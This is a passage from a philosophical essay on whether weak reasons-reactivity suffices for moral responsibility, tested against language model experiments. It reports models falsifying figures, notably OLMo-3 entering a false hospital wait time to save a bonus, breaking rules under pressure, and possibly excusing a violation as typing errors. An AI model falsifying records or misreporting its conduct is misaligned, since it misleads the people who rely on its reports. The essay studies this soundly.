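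The model made these judgments afterwards, when it was acting as a judge and could see the whole record. They are good evidence that it can recognise the reason, and so bear on receptivity, but they don't show that it did so while it was working. When MiniMax-M2.7 spoke of typing errors, it may have been making an excuse, or it may have failed to see what it was doing.

Li and colleagues ran each scenario in two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only made the target attractive. In 80 of 473 pairs, a model broke the rules in one version but not the other, although the files, tools and rules were identical. If the model followed the rules in that other version because they were rules, that run is the single success that weak reactivity requires. In 50 of these pairs, the model broke the rules only under the direct order, as expected if the order made them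 harder to follow. But in the other 30, it broke them only under the milder prompt. Some of these differences may be random, like agent C's draw. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, at temperature zero, so we can't tell from their results how often a model would repeat its choice.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, repeated every choice 32 times. In one scenario, a hospital's average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for three jobs, including that of an administrator named Dana, depends on getting the wait below 30. When asked what Dana should do, the small open model OLMo-3-7B consistently said that she should enter the true figure. When told that it was Dana, the model entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Only the random choice of tokens and the order of the options varied between runs. If the same reason explains why the model did not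 enter 29 in the other 12 runs, its mechanism is weakly reactive, and this is the closest any of these experiments comes to agent C.

The model acted against its own judgment most of the time in 19% of the scenarios that Reblitz-Richardson selected for this analysis. That isn't a general rate, because the selection favoured scenarios in which the model's actions were mixed. To isolate the effect of the temptation, Reblitz-Richardson wrote a second version of each scenario without it and calculated

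E = (D − J) − (D₀ − J₀)

D is the probability the model gives to the wrong option when it acts, J is the same probability when it judges, and D₀ and J₀ are these probabilities without the temptation. The temptation therefore widens the gap between acting and judging by (D − J) − (D₀ − J₀). With the averages for OLMo-3, this is (0.44 − 0.26) − (0.28 − 0.16), or about 0.06. So two-thirds of the 0.18 gap was there without the temptation. One likely cause is that the model reasoned before it judged but had to act at once.

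When the models couldn't reason before either answer, the effect of the temptation over a larger set of 586 scenarios was only 0.018 for OLMo-3 and 0.028 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Tulu 3, which other developers trained from the same initial weights as Meta's model, showed no detectable effect. The gap between judgment and action therefore isn't inevitable in language models. Letting a model reason before it acted also helped. For Llama 3.1, thinking about what was at stake lowered the probability of the wrong option by 35 percentage points more than restating the facts at similar length.

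### Which failures receptivity catches

Some of the failures in these experiments are failures to recognize reasons. OLMo-3's judgment was unstable in 74 of the 208 scenarios in the main part of Reblitz-Richardson's test, and in 58 of those 74 it switched between the right option and the wrong one. Under the requirement of regular receptivity, these switches can count against the model unless something makes them understandable.

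It may also catch a model whose judgments are steady but mistaken. In another 264 scenarios, following an approval rule would let a serious loss fall on someone who wasn't there. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect that person in 54% of cases when it answered at once, but in only 25% after reasoning. Its immediate and reasoned actions clearly differed in 31 cases, and its separate judgment supported the reasoned action in 25 of them, so the model mostly did what it judged right. If the loss was a sufficient reason to break the rule, the fault lies in the model's recognition of reasons, and an interviewer could discover this by asking about other rules and other losses. But if the gap proved to be confined to approval rules, Todd and Tognazzini's dilemma would apply.

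The hospital case is different. Let us suppose that OLMo-3 gave the right answer about Dana however the question was worded, and would give equally sensible answers about every similar case. The interviewer would then have no objection. If the model also had that judgment available when it entered the false figure, the failure came after recognition, and only a stronger condition on reactivity could exclude it.

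## Proposals for a stronger reactivity requirement

A stronger requirement would have to exclude agent C, which recognises every good reason but acts on only one in a hundred, at random. But it shouldn't excuse people who give in to ordinary temptation, which is why Fischer and Ravizza kept the condition weak.

### Weakness of will

Fischer's basketball fan knows that he ought to stay home and finish a manuscript, but he goes to the game anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. It does not excuse him, and if anything, knowing better makes him more blameworthy. But a theory that bases responsibility on responsiveness to reasons risks excusing him, since he failed to respond to one.

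Henry Sidgwick raised a similar problem for Kant. If people are autonomous only when they follow the principles of practical reason, criminals aren't autonomous and we can't hold them responsible. Brink and Nelkin think the solution is to define autonomy as the capacity to follow those principles. They treat responsibility the same way, excusing people who lack the capacity to recognise reasons or act on them, but not people who have it and fail to use it.

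On Fischer and Ravizza's view, one scenario is enough to show that the fan has this capacity, such as staying home because a ticket costs $1,000. Snellen (2023) wants to show that weak-willed people respond to reasons well enough to be responsible. Snellen first considers Julia Annas's comparison of virtue with practical skill, which Annas uses to show that virtuous action can be automatic without being mindless, but the comparison doesn't carry over to weakness of will. Snellen finds Fischer and Ravizza's account promising because it can accommodate the conflict within weak-willed people.

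Weakness of will is a good argument against requiring people to act on every sufficient reason, but it doesn't show that reacting to one is enough. Brink and Nelkin point out that many requirements fall between these two. The fan could still count as responsible under one of them.

### Milder reasons and other backgrounds

One approach still requires only a single scenario but limits which scenarios count. Fischer's "spheres of responsiveness" work like this, but we need a measure of distance between scenarios to make the idea precise.

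Overall similarity to the actual situation, the obvious measure of how close a possibility is, gives the wrong result for Fred, the agoraphobe who would leave his house only in a fire. Suppose the wiring is so bad that the house nearly caught fire on the morning of his daughter's wedding. The fire is then a very close possibility, even though Fred's fear is no less crippling.

It works better to measure how strong a reason the agent needs, which is closer to what Fischer has in mind when he says it is hard to specify how strong an urge must be to exempt someone. If the reason that the agent ignored had force f, the condition could be:

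In at least one scenario where the same mechanism operates, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, with a force of at most k × f, and does otherwise for that reason.

With no limit on k, the condition is the same as weak reactivity. With k = 1, it excuses nearly everyone. In the simple model in which people act on a reason when its force exceeds their resistance, anyone who ignores a reason of force 60 has a resistance of at least 60, so no weaker reason would have moved them either. They could meet the condition only through a scenario in which their resistance was lower. So k must be above 1 if the fan is to count as responsible. Suppose a deadline the next morning, with a force of 70, would have kept him at home. He then meets the condition if k is at least 70/60, or about 1.17. If the wedding has a force of 60 for Fred and the fire has a force of 100, Fred meets the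 condition only if k is at least 1.67. A limit of 1.5 separates the two men, but I could have invented other figures for which no limit does. Nobody can measure these forces in real people, so k stands for a rough judgment that some incentives are too drastic to count.

In *Revising Reasons Reactivity*, Waller (2014) also responds to Fred's case by distinguishing weakly sufficient reasons from strongly sufficient ones. One natural way to draw this distinction is to say that both kinds justify doing otherwise, but a strongly sufficient reason, such as a fire, does so overwhelmingly. The revised condition would then require the agent to do otherwise for a weakly sufficient reason in at least one scenario. Fred fails if only an emergency can move him, while the fan passes because a more pressing deadline would have been enough. Unlike a limit on k, this condition doesn't depend on which reason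 the agent actually ignored.

McKenna proposed in 2005 keeping the reason the same and changing the background against which the agent considers it, much as Haji had suggested varying the agent's other beliefs. If the same deadline would have kept the fan at home had he believed that the team's best player was injured, then he can react to the reason he actually ignored. We no longer have to infer this from his reaction to a ticket price, so the proposal doesn't need the claim that reactivity is all of a piece. Fred's response to the fire doesn't meet this requirement, because his reason for leaving the house is the fire and not the wedding. He would have to be able to leave for the wedding if, for example, he believed that the streets were empty.

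If one other background is enough, though, an unstable model has an advantage. If illegality is what stopped Llama 3.3 in the version of the insider-trading scenario where it never broke the law, then it meets the condition when it breaks the law in another version, because only the wording had to change. Prompt sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a model meets the condition, since the model must refrain because of the illegality. But it gives the model more chances to meet it, which is the opposite of what a stronger condition should do. Requiring the reaction across a suitable range of backgrounds would remove this advantage.

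Agent C meets all of these conditions as long as a single success is enough. If it draws a 1, it acts on the mildest sufficient reason, whatever else it believes. We have to consider how often it reacts to exclude it.

### How often the agent reacts

Brink and Nelkin define moderate responsiveness as regularly recognising sufficient reasons and acting on them. They leave "regularly" vague on purpose, because responsiveness comes in degrees and they don't claim to know exactly where the threshold for responsibility lies. One way to make the reactivity part precise is to require that

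Σ w(s) a(s) ≥ q

The sum covers the scenarios s in which the same mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise. In each one, a(s) is the probability that the agent acts for that reason. The scenario weights w(s) add up to 1, and q is the share required. For agent C the sum is 0.01 whatever the weights, so any q above 0.01 excludes it.

For most agents, the share depends heavily on the weights. Agent B, which stops deleting files for legal cases but not for medical records, would have a share of 0.7 at a company where seven in ten of the sufficient reasons are legal. At a hospital where one in twenty is legal, its share would be 0.05. It would be odd if the same agent had enough control at the company and too little at the hospital.

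Brink and Nelkin suggest grouping scenarios by the kind of reason and other features of the situation. For example, to judge whether someone could have overcome a fear, we might consider only scenarios where the fear is similar in kind or strength. Under this grouping, Agent B has a share of 1 for legal cases and 0 for medical records wherever it works, so it fails the condition when it deletes a patient's records.

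However, the groups can be too narrow. The fan might meet nine deadlines in ten but never miss a play-off game. On play-off nights alone, his share is zero, so the condition excuses him because he is very fond of basketball. At the extreme, every failure belongs to a group of its own, and nobody is responsible for anything they knew they shouldn't do. If the groups are too broad, Fred's everyday successes indoors outweigh his inability to go outside. The best grouping probably follows the source of the difficulty, such as Fred's fear, but we still have to decide how finely to divide difficulties.

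Brink and Nelkin also reject Fischer and Ravizza's view that an agent must recognise some moral reasons but need only react to some reason, moral or not. Suppose an agent recognises that a patient needs her records, but keeps files only when deleting them would cost the company money. Fischer and Ravizza could count this agent as reactive enough, while Brink and Nelkin would want it to act on moral reasons too.

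We could also count the reactions that actually occur. In 2013 the philosopher Nicole Vincent argued that we should examine how a mechanism behaves over time in this world, and require it to respond to reasons sufficiently often. She thinks that Fischer and Ravizza's test, which considers other possible worlds at a single time, can't justify blame or deserved punishment, and she offers hers as a direct replacement. Its advantage is that we can check a record. Fred's ten years indoors are direct evidence against him, so we don't need to speculate about what he would do in a fire.

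Vincent has no firm view about how long the span should be, and mentions a lifetime only as an illustration. The length matters in Fred's case, because he may have gone out every day before his phobia began. A record also depends on luck. Someone who has never faced a serious temptation can have a perfect record without much self-control, and someone facing a first temptation has no relevant record.

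### Reasons that are absent

Carolina Sartorio's objection to Fischer and Ravizza is more basic. If responsibility depends on what actually explains an action, as Frankfurt's examples suggest, then other scenarios should matter only if they help determine the actual causes.

Sartorio (2018), in *Replies to Critics*, illustrates the alternative with Ann, a careful driver on a clear road. Ann would slow down for a speeding ambulance. Sartorio also claims that, on the actual drive, Ann keeps going partly because there is no ambulance, so she is responding to its absence as well as to the road ahead. Similarly, suppose a man steals a library book but would not have done so if he had thought it would ruin his family. He steals it partly because he lacks that belief. On this view, an agent is sensitive to reasons when the actual causes of the action include the absence of reasons to do otherwise.

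This gives a good verdict on agent C without any percentages. Suppose it draws 57 and deletes a patient's records. A court order wouldn't have stopped it, so the absence of a court order isn't among the causes. If it draws 1 and deletes a worthless file, the absence of a reason to keep the file is among the causes. The account therefore treats the two deletions differently, as it should. (This assumes that agent C would have drawn the same number if the reason had been present. If the draw is genuinely a matter of chance, there may be no fact about that.)

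Carlos Moya objects that absences can't cause anything. Sartorio replies that a relation similar to causation would be enough, and borrows one from the philosopher Phil Dowe. The absence of a sprinkler "quasi-causes" a fire if something else, such as an electrical fault, causes the fire, and a sprinkler would have prevented it in the closest scenarios that contain one. The absence of a stuffed animal doesn't quasi-cause the fire, because a stuffed animal wouldn't have prevented it. This account uses possible scenarios again, but only to help explain the actual fire, and Sartorio accepts that use.

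Moya also suggests that the book thief's capacities for practical reasoning are more fundamental than the actual causes of the theft, because they explain both why he stole the book and why he would have refrained in other circumstances. Sartorio can accept this, because her view requires only that responsibility depend directly on the actual causes and leaves open what those causes depend on.

Dowe's test doesn't separate relevant absences from irrelevant ones in an unstable program, since the absence of "It rained on Tuesday" quasi-causes the hash program's approval of a loan. To exclude the program, we have to add that the missing reason would have made a difference because of its content. Fred also passes if a single absent reason is enough, because the absence of a fire is one of the causes of his staying in. Sartorio's approach therefore also has to specify how wide a range of absent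 reasons an agent must be sensitive to.

### Comparing reasons with irrelevant edits

For language models, one could add a requirement based on the comparison with irrelevant edits:

For a suitable share of the sufficient reasons the agent recognises, adding the reason changes the agent's behaviour clearly more often than a matched irrelevant edit does.

Subtracting the effect of irrelevant edits keeps instability from being counted as responsiveness. The hash program would pass a careless test with a 40% threshold, but no effect remains after the subtraction.

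"Clearly" is hard to define. It can't just mean statistically clear, because with 2,000 runs of each kind, the company could be confident that a sufficient reason raises agent C's chance of keeping a file from 0% to 1%. More runs improve the company's evidence without giving agent C more control.

We therefore need a minimum size for the effect. A fixed number of percentage points would be unfair to models that already change their decision often after irrelevant edits. If the irrelevant edits produce a refusal 80% of the time, a reason can add at most 20 points. We can allow for this by dividing the effect by the room left for it:

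e = (R − I) / (1 − I)

As before, R is the refusal rate with the reason, and I is the refusal rate with the irrelevant edit. For the bank's Model A, e is 0.53/0.58, or 0.91, and for Model B it is 0.01/0.39, or 0.03. For agent C, where R and I are instead the rates at which it keeps a file, e is 0.01.

A threshold of 0.5 has some appeal, because the reason would then change what the model does in at least half the cases where it could. OLMo-3 refrained from entering the false waiting time in 12 of 32 runs. If it would always have entered that figure without the reasons against it, and those reasons explain all 12 exceptions, e is 0.375, which fails a threshold of 0.5 but passes one of 0.25. The experiment doesn't show which threshold is right, so anyone who proposes one has to defend it by explaining how much influence reasons must have before an agent controls what it does. They also have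 to say whether the threshold applies to the average over different wordings or to the worst one, because the reason may have no effect under some wordings even when the average is high.

The law of duress sets a standard in another way. As Brink and Nelkin explain, the Model Penal Code excuses a person if someone "of reasonable firmness" would have been unable to resist the threat. A court can apply this without a percentage because it has a rough idea of what most people can resist. We have no comparable idea of what a reasonably firm language model could resist. The average model is a poor standard, since all current models might be too easily swayed.

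### Verdicts on four cases

The table shows how these requirements apply to the hash program, agent A, agent C and the basketball fan. Agent A stops deleting files whenever it sees the word "lawsuit". We can assume that the fan usually meets his deadlines, and that he would have stayed home for a more urgent one, or for this one if he had expected a dull game.

| Requirement | Hash program | Agent A | Agent C | Basketball fan |
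|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction in any one scenario (weak reactivity) | Fails | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Reaction to a reason not much stronger than the actual one | Fails | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Reaction to a weakly sufficient reason | Fails | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Reaction to the same reason against one other background | Fails | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Reaction in a suitable share of scenarios | Fails | Fails | Fails | Meets, unless the groups are too narrow |
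| Reaction often enough over time | Fails | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| Absent reasons among the actual causes | Fails | Fails | Fails, except on a draw of 1 | Meets |
| Reasons change the act clearly more than irrelevant edits | Fails | Fails if the controls are good | Fails | Probably meets |

The hash program and agent A fail every requirement, including the original one, because neither acts for a reason, so we don't need a stronger reactivity requirement to exclude them. If we dropped "for that reason", the hash program would meet all the one-scenario requirements and a share requirement of up to about half. All the stronger conditions therefore need those words.

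Agent A fails the last requirement only if the company chooses a suitable irrelevant edit, such as a note saying that the lawsuit is over. If the company used a note about the weather instead, Agent A would appear perfectly responsive.

### Excusing too many people

The main objection to the requirements that exclude agent C is that they would also excuse many people who are plainly responsible. Suppose the fan has a colleague who has skipped nineteen of his last twenty deadlines to watch basketball. With a threshold of one half, the fan is responsible for his single lapse, but his colleague isn't responsible for any of his nineteen. Behaving worse would therefore give someone a stronger excuse. This is a serious problem for Vincent's test, which relies directly on the record.

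A defender can reply that a capacity may be strong even if its owner often fails to use it. The colleague might meet every deadline he tried to meet, so we should count how often he succeeds when he tries. That seems right for someone who simply prefers basketball. But some people, such as those with clinical depression, can't bring themselves to try, and a test that considers only cases where they try would miss this. We would have to find out whether someone who didn't try could have tried.

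Stephen Morse doubts that we can distinguish an urge that someone couldn't resist from one that they could have resisted but didn't. Brink and Nelkin answer that this is a problem about evidence, and no worse than distinguishing people who can't see that something is wrong from people who haven't paid attention. This is a fair answer to Morse, because he accepts that responsibility requires the capacity to recognise reasons, but it is less helpful to someone who has to set the threshold for reactivity.

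A stronger requirement also needn't account for every excuse. Suppose a robber threatens to hurt a woman's child unless she drives the getaway car. Her self-control may be normal, but her situation excuses her. Brink and Nelkin therefore treat a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing as a separate condition from an agent's capacities. They consider that each could have its own fixed standard or that the two could interact. Either way, her compliance isn't evidence of weak reactivity.

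Chandra Sripada's fallibility paradox challenges reasons-responsiveness theories in general. In his example, someone performs a demanding mental task many times, fully committed to doing her best. Even if she succeeds on 99.9% of trials, she has a 99.3% chance of making at least one mistake in 5,000. Each mistake comes from a process that responds very well to reasons, so these theories seem to imply that she is responsible for it. But she cannot prevent rare mistakes, however hard she tries.

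A stronger requirement would excuse her only if it demanded success on every trial, because she meets every threshold up to 99.9%. But that requirement would also excuse the fan, the book thief and everyone else who knowingly does the wrong thing. The paradox therefore shows that if we kept raising the requirement to deal with cases like hers, it could quickly excuse too many people.

The reply about capacities applies here too. On the trial where she slips, she still has her excellent capacity but fails to exercise it successfully. This explains why the theory counts her as responsible, but it doesn't make the result much easier to accept, because she was already making an effort, while the fan could have made one and didn't. No threshold for reactivity captures that difference. Sripada argues that the replies available to these theories don't work. Even if that is right, the paradox gives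 us no reason to prefer weak reactivity to a moderate requirement, because the person who slips meets both.

### Leaving the condition as it is

Fischer and Ravizza can keep weak reactivity as the minimum for responsibility and let a theory of praise and blame account for further differences in how well agents react to reasons, as they do with Fred. In a related proposal, *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) observe that we ordinarily hold people more or less responsible, while most theories specify only the minimum. They extend Fischer and Ravizza's account to cover degrees of responsibility.

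This is an attractive way to avoid choosing a threshold. Any share between zero and one looks arbitrary, but there is a real difference between an agent that can react to reasons and one that can't. Fred would pass narrowly, and the fan would pass easily. Nobody's judgment controls their actions by lottery, so agent C is not a serious problem for a theory about people.

To say how responsible Fred is, however, we still need to know which scenarios count and how much weight each has. Some decisions, such as whether to convict someone, also require a yes or no. And if we suppose that agent C has also made its mechanism its own, it remains a counterexample to the claim that Fischer and Ravizza's conditions are jointly sufficient. When it draws 57 and deletes a patient's records, no reason could have made a difference, so it seems wrong to call it even slightly responsible. Weak reactivity is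 therefore defensible as a necessary condition, but the sufficient condition needs something stronger, such as regular reaction to reasons of the relevant kind.

### Models and people

Each of these proposals can use the same standard for models and people. Even the comparison with irrelevant edits applies to people. If a judge's sentences depended as much on the typeface of the file as on the facts of the case, we would doubt that the judge was responding to the facts. The main difference is in the evidence we can collect, because the bank can give its model the same application a thousand times in fresh conversations, but nobody can make a judge forget a case and decide it again.

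Some of the proposals need extra decisions before we can apply them to models. For Vincent's test, we have to decide whose record counts. A person has one history, whereas copies of a model may handle a million conversations in a day under different system prompts. If the record belongs to the model's weights, what the model does for a travel company counts towards its responsibility at a bank. If it belongs to each conversation, most records will be too short to show anything. To measure a share of scenarios, we have to decide how much each scenario counts. A company could base this on its logs of real requests, but the result would then apply only to that company's use of the model.

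It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to try harder. The nearest equivalent may be reasoning before it acts, which helped Llama 3.1 in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment. A model that answers at once and gets it wrong may have a capacity it isn't using, much like the fan. But the fan decides whether to make an effort, whereas the developer or the user often decides whether a model reasons first. If the company has turned reasoning off to save money, the failure to use the capacity looks more like the company's than the model's.
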